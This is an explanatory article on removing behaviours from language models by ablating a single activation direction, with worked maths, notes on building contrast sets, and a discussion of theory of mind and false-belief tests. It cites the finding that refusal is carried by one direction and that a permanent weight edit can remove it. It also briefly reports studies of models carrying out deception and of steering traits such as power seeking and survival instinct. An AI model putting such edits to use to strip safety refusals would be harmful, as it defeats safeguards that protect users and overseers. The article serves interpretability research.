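# When to remove a behaviour from a language model by ablating one direction, and why theory of mind resists it

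## What directional ablation does and what theory of mind is

Directional ablation is a way to switch off a behaviour in a language model, without retraining, by removing one direction from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way from a text to the next word. Someone with access to the model's weights collects examples with and without the behaviour, computes a single vector from them, and subtracts each activation's component along that vector while the model runs. The technique became widely known after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction governs whether chat models refuse a request. Researchers have since tried it on other behaviours.

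A developer may want to stop a model from doing something unwanted, such as slipping into French when the user wrote in English or dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Or the developer may want to remove an ability altogether. In both cases, the rest of the model should go on working as before. Whether deleting one direction can achieve this depends on how the model represents the behaviour or ability internally, which varies a great deal from one target to another. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or know and to predict their behaviour from it, is hard to remove this way.

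### The residual stream and a direction in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in a real model has some thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network known as an MLP, which works on each token position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that one layer amounts to two additions:

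x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A Bau Lab course page credits the idea of the residual stream to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", a post by the AI company Anthropic.

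An early layer can pass information to a later one only through this stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one such subspace had three dimensions. Directional ablation assumes a subspace with only one dimension, the smallest possible.

A direction is a vector of length one in the residual stream that researchers take to represent some property of the text or of the upcoming answer. They measure how strongly an activation x expresses a direction r with the dot product r·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

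The usual way to find a direction is to take the average activation on examples with the behaviour, subtract the average on examples without it, and scale the result to length one. This gives the difference-in-means direction. For example, suppose a model answers some prompts in French and others in English, and we record its activation for each prompt at the same layer and token position. If the stream has only three dimensions, and the average activation is (5, 5, 1) before a French answer and (2, 1, 1) before an English one, the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The calculation requires no training, but r also includes every other difference between the two sets of examples. If the French prompts all happened to be about cooking, r would partly represent cooking.

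### The cut

Directional ablation subtracts from each activation its component along the chosen direction. For a unit vector r,

x' = x − r(r·x)

For the activation x = (2, 1, 2) and the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from above, the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, so the activation has a component of 2 along r. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product r·x' is 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0, so x' has no component along r, and repeating the operation changes nothing. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged, including the whole of the third entry.

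Removing the component at only one layer would achieve little, because the residual stream is a running sum and the next layer may add the component back. The ablation therefore has to be repeated at every layer. Arditi and colleagues apply it twice per layer, before attention and again between attention and the MLP. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, apply it at both of those points and also at the layer's output. The ablation also has to cover every token position, because attention at the last token draws on the vectors of all the earlier tokens, and a component left in any of them could still affect the answer.

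This procedure guarantees that the input to every later layer has no component along r. Experiments are needed to determine whether the behaviour disappears, because the model may also represent it along other directions. The direction r may also represent things besides the behaviour.

Ablating a direction can leave most of the behaviour in place. Aamir and Bin Adil studied capitulation, a model's habit of abandoning a correct answer once the user pushes back. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, ablating the capitulation direction at every layer lowered the rate of reversed answers by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), which was roughly a quarter of the reversals.

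*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had more success with responses that go off the rails, which it calls derails. The experiment used two splits of the data and generated answers to the same test items with no ablation, with the fitted direction ablated, and with a random direction ablated. In the first split, ablating the fitted direction turned 14 derails into normal responses and 2 normal responses into derails, and 9 derails remained. In the second, it turned 18 derails into normal responses and none the other way, and 5 remained. Ablating a random direction didn't change the behaviour, but it altered the text of 42 out of 50 completions in the first split and 44 out of 50 in the second. Ablating any direction disturbs a model somewhat, so a change in wording is not evidence that the ablation affected the target behaviour.

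### The same cut, made in the weights

The ablation described so far happens while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues prove in a few lines that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect.

Let W be a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. It takes some input t from inside the layer and adds W t to the stream, so the stream goes from x to x + W t. Now ablate r from the result:

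(x + W t) − r(r·(x + W t)) = [x − r(r·x)] + [W t − r(r·W t)]

If every earlier contribution has already lost its component along r, then r·x = 0 and the first bracket is simply x. The second bracket equals W' t, where

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

and rᵀW is the row of numbers that results from taking the dot product of r with each column of W. So ablating the sum is the same as leaving the stream alone and using W' in place of W. The columns of W are the vectors that this part of the model can add to the stream, in whatever mixture the input calls for. W' has the same columns with the component along r taken out of each, and no mixture of such columns can produce any r.

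In the toy example, ablating the stream after an addition gives the same result as ablating the contribution before adding it. Suppose the stream is (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has no component along r, and the next part of the model adds (1, 0.5, 1). The sum is (1.8, −0.1, 3), which has a component of 1 along r, and ablation leaves (1.2, −0.9, 3). If we ablate the contribution first, (1, 0.5, 1) loses its component of 1 along r and becomes (0.4, −0.3, 1). Adding that to the stream also gives (1.2, −0.9, 3).

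The proof depends on covering every earlier contribution to the stream, so the weight edit, called weight orthogonalization, must change everything that writes to it: the matrix that turns tokens into their first vectors, the matrix for token positions if the model has one, the output matrices of attention and of the MLPs, and any constant terms that these add. If the edit misses one, r gets back into the stream. If it covers them all, the model behaves exactly as it does with the cut made at running time. A developer can turn off the running-time cut between requests, whereas the weight edit stays in the model file, including any copies.

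The idea of erasing a property at every layer is older than its use on refusal. The forum post that previewed *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) cites "concept scrubbing" as a precedent. Belrose and colleagues introduced that method in 2023 and used it to remove a model's ability to represent parts of speech and, separately, gender bias.

### Steering and lesions are different operations

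Additive steering, which is easy to confuse with ablation, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to induce or strengthen a behaviour. Adding 3r to x = (2, 1, 2) gives (3.8, 3.4, 2), which raises the component along r from 2 to 5. Arditi and colleagues do this at only one layer because the residual stream carries the addition to later layers.

Steering with a negative multiple shifts every activation the other way by the same amount, whereas ablation sets each activation's component along the direction to zero and so has no strength to choose. Subtracting 2r from (2, 1, 2) gives the ablated vector only because that activation happened to have a component of 2. The same subtraction would leave a component of 3 in an activation that started with 5, and −2 in one that started with none. Adding the direction also tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removing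 it tests whether the model needs it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* runs both tests because a direction can pass one and fail the other.

A unit lesion sets chosen individual activation values to zero. Each value is one entry of a vector, and a direction usually runs across many entries. Zeroing the second entry of x = (2, 1, 2) gives (2, 0, 2), which still has a component of 1.2 along r. To be sure of removing the component along r, a lesion must zero both the first and second entries, which leaves (0, 0, 2), whereas ablation left (0.8, −0.6, 2). Both methods remove the component along r, but the lesion also removes a component at right angles to r that may have served a different purpose. Arditi and colleagues cite a long line of work in which directions behave more like meaningful features than single units do, which is a reason to prefer ablation where it works. The difference matters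 for claims about theory of mind because researchers have also tried to remove it with lesions.

### The false-belief task

David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978 for the ability to understand and predict what agents do in terms of their mental states (Leslie, 1994). The standard test is a short story. In the version in *1985 paper on the theory of mind* (Saxe, 2008), Sally puts her ball in a brown basket and goes outside. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a green box. The test question is where Sally will look for her ball when she comes back.

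A false-belief task is a question about a story that a child or a model can answer correctly only by separating what a character believes from what is true. For example, a girl puts a ball in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. Asked where she will look for it, most five-year-olds say the basket, because she thinks the ball is still there. Three-year-olds say the box, where the ball really is.

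The experimenter also asks where the ball is now, as a control question. A child who gets that wrong has not followed the story, so the child's answer about Sally is not evidence about how they understand beliefs. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* used three such questions with a variant in which the character, Sarah, watches her father move the toy. The experimenters asked where Sarah had put the toy, whether she had watched, and where her father had moved it, and they retold the story to any child who got one wrong. Sarah saw the move, so she correctly believes the toy is in the new place, and that is the right answer. Anyone who passes the Sally story by always naming the first hiding place will fail this one.

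Even with good control questions, a wrong answer can have several causes. Saxe's article on autism describes how researchers ruled one out. Children with autism often fail the Sally story, and critics suggested that the true difficulty was impulse control, because the child has to resist pointing at the ball's real location. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised a story with the same structure that doesn't involve anyone's thoughts. Sally photographs the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball to the box, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Children with autism pass this version, so their difficulty with the original has to do with thoughts in particular.

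The same reasoning applies to an ablated model. If it now fails the Sally story, it may have lost theory of mind or the ability to track where things were and where they are now. If it also fails the photograph story, its problem is broader than theory of mind.

### The parts of theory of mind

Theory of mind covers more than false belief. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that sorts it into seven parts: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. Sally's story can illustrate all seven. She believes the ball is in the basket, wants it, and intends to fetch it. From outside she could not see Anne at the box (percept), so she does not know that the ball has moved (knowledge). She will be surprised or cross when she finds the basket empty. If she then says to Anne, "How odd, it must have walked off", Anne should understand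 that Sally does not mean this literally. *CogToM*'s own example of non-literal communication is a remark about the temperature of a room, meant as a request to close the window.

Their benchmark has 8,513 items across 46 types of task, and they tested 22 models on it, up to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025. Overall accuracy rose from about 50% for the Llama 2 models of 2023 to more than 80% for the strongest models. Scores were much less even across the parts of theory of mind. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotion, desire and non-literal communication. On percepts, meaning what another person can see or otherwise sense from where they are, the median was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores on belief and knowledge varied widely between models.

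Scores also varied widely within the parts. Models averaged about 95% on a task about people with several desires but about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, another desire task, which asks about someone else's tastes. These scores call for some caution because GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, also drafted most of the items, though people checked them. Nor do uneven scores prove that models use a separate mechanism for each part, since the percept items may be hard for spatial reasons that have little to do with minds. Still, anyone who proposes to delete "the theory-of-mind direction" should be able to say which of these abilities it is supposed to represent.

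### Why a pass is not proof

Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. This matters for removal because a test that does not measure the ability cannot show that the ability is gone.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human* (2026) cites Michal Kosinski's early finding that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite the 2024 version of his study, in which the stronger GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. That version was much stricter. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, and a task counted as solved only if the model answered all eight of its scenarios correctly.

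Classic stories such as Sally's appear in many textbooks and web pages, so their answers may be in a model's training data. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch to avoid this contamination. Models still scored above chance on it, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones, but GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman raised a deeper objection. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 often answered as though she still had one. He concluded that such models probably do not have theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann report a reply by Pi and colleagues, who argue that many of these errors have little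 to do with beliefs. A system that has only read about the world may fail to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag, and many of the errors went away when the researchers stated this in the story. Later models also handle such changes better than GPT-3.5 did. Pi and colleagues' reply seems right, but it does not show that the unaltered stories measured belief reasoning. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an intermediate view that exposure to enough language teaches part of what it takes to pass a false-belief test, while the rest depends on human qualities that the models lack.

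Two surveys, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human* and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone thinks or will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. Most benchmarks test the literal kind. A model could pass those benchmarks by naming Sally's belief correctly every time, yet still talk to Sally as if she knew about the box. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the matter as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

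If false-belief scores drop after an ablation, the ablation may therefore have removed the model's ability to reason about beliefs, or only its ability to handle a familiar kind of story. If the model relied on the second ability in the test but on something else in conversation, its behaviour towards users could stay the same.

### Why remove it, and why keep it

The case for removing theory of mind from a model is that deliberate deception depends on it. Deceiving someone on purpose means causing them to hold a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann, following the psychologists who devised the first false-belief task, point out that the deceiver must treat that false belief as a sub-goal of their own plan. A system that could not represent false beliefs could not do this. They also cite Thilo Hagendorff's finding that larger models such as GPT-4 can carry out deceptive strategies, for instance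 in a scenario where a burglar asks an agent where something is. Manipulation uses more of theory of mind, since it helps to know what a person wants and fears as well as what they believe.

The case for keeping theory of mind is that nearly all useful conversation also depends on it. People fit their words to what they think their listeners already know, and Keller and Eisenmann say that theory of mind supports, among other things, empathy and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). A model without it would miss the request in the remark about the cold room. It would explain fractions to an accountant, and it would answer a question based on a mistake without addressing the mistake.

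A tutor who notices a pupil's mistaken belief and a swindler who notices a customer's make the same inference and differ only in how they use it. If a model also uses one mechanism for both purposes, ablating that mechanism can't stop the swindling without also impairing the teaching.

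## Choosing the target and collecting contrasting examples

Before removing something from a model, a developer has to decide whether it is a behavioural tendency or a capability. A tendency is something the model is disposed to do, such as answering in French or praising whatever the user has written, while a capability is something it can work out, whether or not it shows it, such as what a French sentence means or where Sally will look for her ball. Directional ablation suits tendencies much better, because a single direction may control which of two things the model does when it is capable of both. Ablating that direction changes which one the model does without removing its ability to do either.

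### Switches and abilities

Ablating one direction can change the language a model answers in, at least in small models. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, gave Qwen 3.5-2B Chinese prompts and ablated a language direction at one layer at a time, setting the component to its average over both languages instead of to zero. Without ablation, 89% of the characters in the answers were Chinese. Ablation in the early and middle layers didn't change this, but at the last layer it cut the share to 18%, and the model answered mostly in English. Llama-3.2-1B also fell back on English. A model can still understand Chinese while it answers in English. When Srivastav steered Qwen towards English by adding a direction, it responded to a Chinese news item about the Nobel committee's attempts to reach Bob Dylan by discussing the item in English.

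Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested whether models can still reason without their language-specific directions. They removed several such directions from the middle layers of ten models and restored them in the upper layers so that the answers stayed in the user's language. Average accuracy on maths problems in 11 languages rose in all ten, for example from 69.8% to 70.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 44.7% to 48.2% in a Llama model trained to reason. The gains are small, but the concern was that accuracy would fall. In a separate test on Qwen-2.5-7B, the more of these directions they removed, the more often the model answered French, Japanese, Thai and Swahili prompts in English. Even without any intervention, a model's ability to answer correctly can be separate from its tendency to use the right language. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of language control, found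 that Qwen-3-32B often gives the correct answer in the wrong language when prompts mix languages.

A direction can also trigger an ability that lies elsewhere in the model. Models trained to reason at length often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought to try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a backtracking direction from a base model, which lacks that training. Adding the direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model therefore has the direction but lacks whatever turns it into backtracking. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports more ability in base models. It trains vectors that bring out particular reasoning behaviours in the base model, and uses a classifier taken from the reasoning model to decide when to add each one. The two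 results may not conflict, because the first paper averages activations to get its direction while the second trains its vectors. In both cases, though, the vector triggers a process that the rest of the model carries out.

Some directions that look like switches may also carry part of an ability. *LangFIR* (2026) ablated the two features most specific to a language at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with much less effect on other languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same kind of test. If the language is Polish, for example, worse prediction could mean that the model has lost some of its Polish, or only that it now predicts English words where Polish ones should come. Asking questions in English about a Polish text would help distinguish these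 explanations.

Asking for the behaviour in a different way is usually the best test of whether a target is a tendency or a capability. If a model that has stopped answering in French can still translate a French letter when told to, it has lost only the tendency. It also helps to look at what the model does instead. A model that has lost a tendency does something else sensible, such as answering in English, while one that has lost a capability makes mistakes. If a plain instruction in the prompt turns the target on and off, it is probably a tendency.

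Theory of mind counts as a capability rather than a tendency. Suppose an ablated model wrongly answers that Sally will look for the ball in the box. The developer can then ask whether Sally knows that the ball has moved, or have the model write what she says when she opens the basket. If the model has her cry out that the ball is gone, it can still infer what she believed, and the ablation has only changed how it answers one kind of question. Some tendencies are closely related to theory of mind, such as pointing out a user's mistaken assumption unprompted. If the developer actually objects to one of those, it is a much easier target for ablation.

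Bas and Novak (2025) made the largest comparison across kinds of target in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, using additive steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100, and compared steering with telling the model what to do. Steering did slightly better on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on unwanted dispositions such as sycophancy and deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse on impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, which takes knowledge (51.4 against 89.1). This fits the distinction between tendencies and capabilities but is weak evidence about removal, since a vector that cannot supply facts about Curie might still damage the model's access to them.

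### Finding a marker

A marker is a sign in the output that a developer can use to judge whether a behaviour is present. The developer needs a marker to sort examples into those with and without the behaviour, and later to count how often the behaviour survives the ablation. A marker is clear if anyone who sees only the text would agree on whether it is present, and if it rarely appears for any other reason than the behaviour.

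The language a model answers in is about the easiest behaviour to detect. Srivastav measured the share of characters in Chinese script and, for Spanish, which shares its alphabet with English, used a program that identifies languages. Zhao and colleagues used a similar program that covers more than 1,600 languages. But a high score can be misleading. Steering at Qwen's last layer gave almost pure Chinese at every strength, but interventions there tended to produce repetitive loops, so Srivastav also measured how often phrases recurred.

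Flattery can't be scored by counting characters or words. "This is a superb poem" is flattery only when the poem is bad, so whoever scores the answer has to judge the poem too. Bas and Novak used another model, GPT-4.1, as the scorer, with separate instructions for each trait. They also had it score coherence and relevance, both of which steering reduced by nearly half compared with prompting. A model judge can score warmth as flattery, and its errors then affect both the contrast set and the final score. One way to avoid this is to choose a narrower target that is much easier to score, such as the capitulation that Aamir and Bin Adil measured by counting reversed answers. But a model could stop capitulating and still praise bad poems.

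Many steering studies turn the behaviour into a multiple-choice question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses one dataset for short-sightedness that offers a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week. The score is the logit of the answer that fits the behaviour minus the logit of the one that does not, where a logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next token. This measure is precise and needs no judge, but preferring one letter in a quiz is different from showing the behaviour in conversation. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, removed the answer choices from some of their questions and had a model judge the free answers. The judge's scores correlated with the logit scores but were noisier.

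Belief reasoning is harder still, since it shows only in right answers, and other skills can produce those. A model may write "She will look in the basket" because it has worked out what Sally believes, because it has memorised the story, or because it is naming the first place mentioned. The control questions and photograph stories described earlier reduce this uncertainty across a whole set of answers, but no single sentence in the output identifies belief reasoning the way a Chinese character identifies Chinese.

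This also limits what a contrast set for theory of mind can contain. For the language a model answers in, half the examples show the behaviour and half do not. For belief reasoning, researchers usually compare stories that require it, such as Sally's, with stories that do not, such as the photograph version. The resulting direction may then represent the topic of people and their thoughts, which a model could recognise even if it could not work out what anyone thinks.

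### Building the contrast set

A contrast set consists of matched examples with and without the target, from which a developer estimates a direction. If the target is the language of the answer, the developer could collect a French and an English answer to each of several hundred questions, matched in content and approximate length, and compute the difference-in-means direction from the two sets of answers. Srivastav estimated directions from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences in United Nations documents and tested them on sentences from a different collection. Translation keeps the topic the same within each pair, and a direction that works on the second collection cannot depend on diplomatic language alone.

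Differences that the developer did not intend, like the cooking in the earlier example, can ruin an ablation. Suppose the French answers are also longer, and the two averages differ by 3 along a language direction and by 4 along a length direction at right angles to it. Scaled to length one, the difference is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the first entry is language and the second length. Now take an activation with a language component of 5 and nothing else, x = (5, 0, 0). Its dot product with r is 3, and ablation gives

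x' = (5, 0, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, −2.4, 0)

Most of the language component remains, and the activation has gained a length component. In general, if c is the cosine between the ablated direction and the true one (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles), ablation removes a fraction c² of a component along the true direction. Here c is 0.6, so ablation removes 36% and leaves 64%. Additive steering can compensate for a poor direction by adding more of it, but ablation has no adjustable strength.

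Besides length and topic, the direction often picks up wording. If every example with the behaviour has the answer "A", the direction will partly represent the letter A. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, assigned the letters at random for each question. Even this may not be enough. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens explained some of the unreliability of steering even with balanced data. A subtler confound can arise when the target is the language the model answers in. If the French answers all follow French questions, the direction may represent the language of the question. The developer can avoid this by including French questions that ask for an English answer and English questions that ask for a French one.

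The format of the prompts can change the direction a great deal without making steering noticeably better or worse. Braun kept the behaviours and questions the same and compared seven ways of bringing out the behaviour. Some formats added the answer at the end, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and others combined these. Directions for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats, so some were almost at right angles, but on average they steered about equally well. One likely reason the directions differ is that activations recorded while a model is about to choose an answer reflect different computation from those recorded just after the answer.

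Matched examples are sometimes impossible to get. When a model backtracks during long reasoning, for example, nobody has the same passage without the backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to compare the examples that have the behaviour with the whole dataset. This gives the same direction as comparing them with the examples that lack it. If a fraction p of the dataset has the behaviour, the average over the whole dataset is p times the average with the behaviour plus (1 − p) times the average without. Subtracting this from the average with the behaviour leaves (1 − p) times the usual difference, which is shorter but points the same way. The method's weakness is that the examples aren't matched, so if models backtrack mostly on hard problems, the direction will partly represent difficulty.

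A simple check for a suspected confound is to build a second contrast set that varies only the confound, for example long and short answers all in English, and compute its direction too. A high cosine between the two directions means that the first also encodes length.

### How many examples

Even with perfect matching, a small contrast set gives a poor direction, because each average includes random error. This error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let s be the distance between the two true averages, d the number of entries in an activation, and n the number of examples in each class. Suppose every entry of every activation varies independently with the same standard deviation σ.

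Averaging n examples leaves an error with variance σ²/n in each entry. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, which gives 2σ²/n per entry, so the squared length of the whole error is about 2σ²d/n. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a random error lies at right angles to any given direction. The estimate is therefore close to the long side of a right-angled triangle with other sides s and √(2σ²d/n). The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is

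cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2σ²d/(ns²))

This example uses s = 5, σ = 0.5 and d = 4096, the number of entries in Llama-2-7B's residual stream. The last column shows how much of a component along the true direction would remain after ablating the estimated direction.

| Examples per class | Length of the error | Cosine with the true direction | Component left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.1 | 0.44 | 80% |
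| 200 | 3.2 | 0.84 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 4% |

With 20 examples per class, the error is twice as long as the difference the developer is looking for. If ablating a direction estimated this poorly fails to remove the behaviour, the failure is almost no evidence about whether the behaviour has a single direction. This matters when a theory-of-mind contrast set has only a few dozen stories. Under the formula, halving the distance s quadruples the number of examples needed.

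Real activations are less tidy than this. Some entries vary far more than others, and they tend to vary together. Unequal noise is easy to allow for. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when one average is fixed and the other comes from N random examples, the total variance of the difference is the summed variance of all the entries divided by N. If both averages come from samples, the two sums add, and their total takes the place of 2σ²d. Bhattarai and Alhanai use this same total in their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared distance between the averages divided by the summed variances of both classes. In terms of that ratio,

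cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

In the example, the SNR is 25/2048, or about 0.012. Estimating it from a small sample gives too high a figure, because sampling error lengthens the measured difference. With 20 examples per class, the measured squared distance would be about 25 + 102 = 127, roughly five times the true value.

Noise that runs mostly along a few directions is a bigger problem than noise spread over thousands of harmless dimensions, because the error runs along the same few directions and the estimate may pick up a particular unrelated property, such as topic. Matching the examples helps, because two answers to the same question share much of their variation, and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. A matched set can therefore need fewer examples than the formula gives.

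Braun measured how many matched pairs are needed to get a stable direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun took random subsets of 500 pairs and compared the direction from each subset with the direction from all 500. For most behaviours, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These cosines are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the direction they were compared with. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that directions from 5 to 30 examples varied too widely for them to detect differences between prompt formats.

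The formula also explains why Bas and Novak saw steering improve as they added examples, even though the measured difference between the averages became smaller. With few examples, much of the difference's length is error, and averaging over more examples reduces that error. The length of the difference is therefore a bad guide to the quality of a direction.

### When the examples disagree

More examples reduce random error, but they cannot help if the examples don't share a direction. Suppose the behaviour moves the activation along one direction in half of the pairs, and by the same amount along a perpendicular direction in the other half. The average difference then approaches the diagonal between them, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. More pairs make the estimate of this diagonal more accurate, but ablating it still removes at best half of the component in any one example. With four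 such directions the cosine is 0.5, and three quarters of the component remains. If some examples move in opposite directions, they cancel out and the average may represent very little.

Braun tested whether this explains why steering works for some behaviours and not others, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and the same 36 behaviours, which cover the assistant's personality, its attitudes on politics and ethics, and potentially dangerous inclinations. For each behaviour, Braun computed a direction from 250 matched pairs at layer 13, added it to the activations while the model answered 500 new questions, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Steering moved the model away from the behaviour on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% for the behaviour that steered most reliably to 50% for the one that steered least reliably.

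Agreement among the examples predicted much of this. Braun measured it by taking the difference between the two activations in each pair and averaging its cosine with the overall direction. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. The typical difference within a pair was about twice as long as the average difference vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for the worst, where far more had cancelled out in the averaging.

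Separation between the two classes was the other predictor. One projects every activation onto the line through the two averages and sees how much the classes overlap. The measure is

d' = |average with − average without| / √(½(variance with + variance without))

A d' of 4 means that the averages lie four standard deviations apart and the classes hardly overlap, while at 0.5 they mostly overlap. Behaviours with a higher d' steered better and backfired less often. Braun found a similar pattern when projecting onto directions from two trained classifiers, though the classes overlapped much less, even for behaviours that steered badly. But some direction can nearly always separate 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels are random, so a classifier that separates its own training examples perfectly doesn't show that the model has a clean direction for the behaviour.

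Braun's experiments cover one rather old model, but the pattern holds more widely. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Across the models, how well a direction steered had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with SNR and 0.63 to 0.82 with agreement among the examples. They also built artificial activations with a known true direction, and SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched it. This suggests that these measures predict steering because they reflect whether the developer has found the right direction.

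Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, the gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success, which is indistinguishable from zero. This may be partly because they used only the size of the gap, whereas d' and SNR divide it by the spread. When Bhattarai and Alhanai tried the squared gap alone on their persona datasets, it predicted steering less well than the full ratio in five of the six models. Bas and Novak also measured success by having a judge score free text, while the others compared logits in multiple-choice questions. A good ratio therefore suggests that steering will work on multiple-choice questions, but it is weaker evidence that steering will work in conversation.

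High agreement between pairs can also come from a confound. In Braun's comparison of formats, the directions converged fastest when the examples put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before the question and left out the answer. Most of these directions reached a cosine above 0.95 with ten pairs, but they steered no better than the rest. Every example with the behaviour had much the same instruction in front of it, so the agreement may have come largely from the instruction.

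Low agreement is also ambiguous, because noise alone can produce it. In the example with s = 5, the difference within a single pair is about 45 units long, of which only 5 lie along the true direction, so its cosine with that direction is about 0.11. All the pairs share that direction, and a developer could find it with more examples. To tell noise from real disagreement, the developer can split the contrast set in two, first at random and then by topic or type of task, and compare the directions computed from each half. If the random halves give different directions, the set is too small. If they agree but the sorted halves do not, the set contains several directions, and the developer needs to find out how many it takes to control the behaviour.

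All of this evidence comes from adding directions, and the studies did not test whether the same measures predict how well ablation works. They may well matter at least as much for ablation, because ablating a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the component in place.

### Wrong examples in the set

Contrast sets often contain mistakes, especially now that models write many of them. Anderson and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by deliberately corrupting good sets. They used three models with three to seven billion parameters and six behaviours, including short-sightedness, power seeking and survival instinct. Each set had 800 pairs for computing the direction and 200 for testing, and they corrupted up to 40% of the pairs. Steering mostly kept working until 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted. But they had chosen behaviours that already steered well, so behaviours that are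 harder to steer may tolerate less corruption.

The kind of mistake in the pairs mattered more than the number of mistakes. Replacing pairs with strings of random characters had little effect on most behaviours, but swapping the labels of pairs did noticeable harm once the share passed 20%, because each swapped pair cancels a good one. If a fraction p of the pairs have their labels swapped, the average difference shrinks to (1 − 2p) times the length it would have with correct labels, which is 60% of that length when p is 20% and 20% when p is 40%. In the experiments, both swapped labels and random text shortened the difference but barely changed its angle.

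These two kinds of mistake should harm ablation less than they harmed steering. The developer scales the direction to length one, so a loss of length alone has no effect. Swapped labels still make the direction less accurate, because they shrink the useful difference but not the random error. In the earlier example with 200 examples per class, swapping 20% of the labels would lower the cosine from 0.84 to about 0.68.

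Replacing some pairs with examples of a different behaviour did more damage. It pulled the direction towards that behaviour, so steering usually weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the other one. Ablating such a direction would leave part of the target behaviour in place and remove part of the other. Anderson and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 8,068 pairs, about ten times as many. The results varied less from run to run, but the damage was much the same.

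Anderson and colleagues had more success with Lee and Valiant's method of averaging, which finds the centre of the examples and gives less weight to those far from it. This undid most of the damage from random text and much of the damage from swapped labels. Several other methods for resisting outliers did almost nothing, and some failed to find any outliers. The researchers attribute this to activations that don't follow the bell curve those methods rely on, and to having fewer examples than dimensions.

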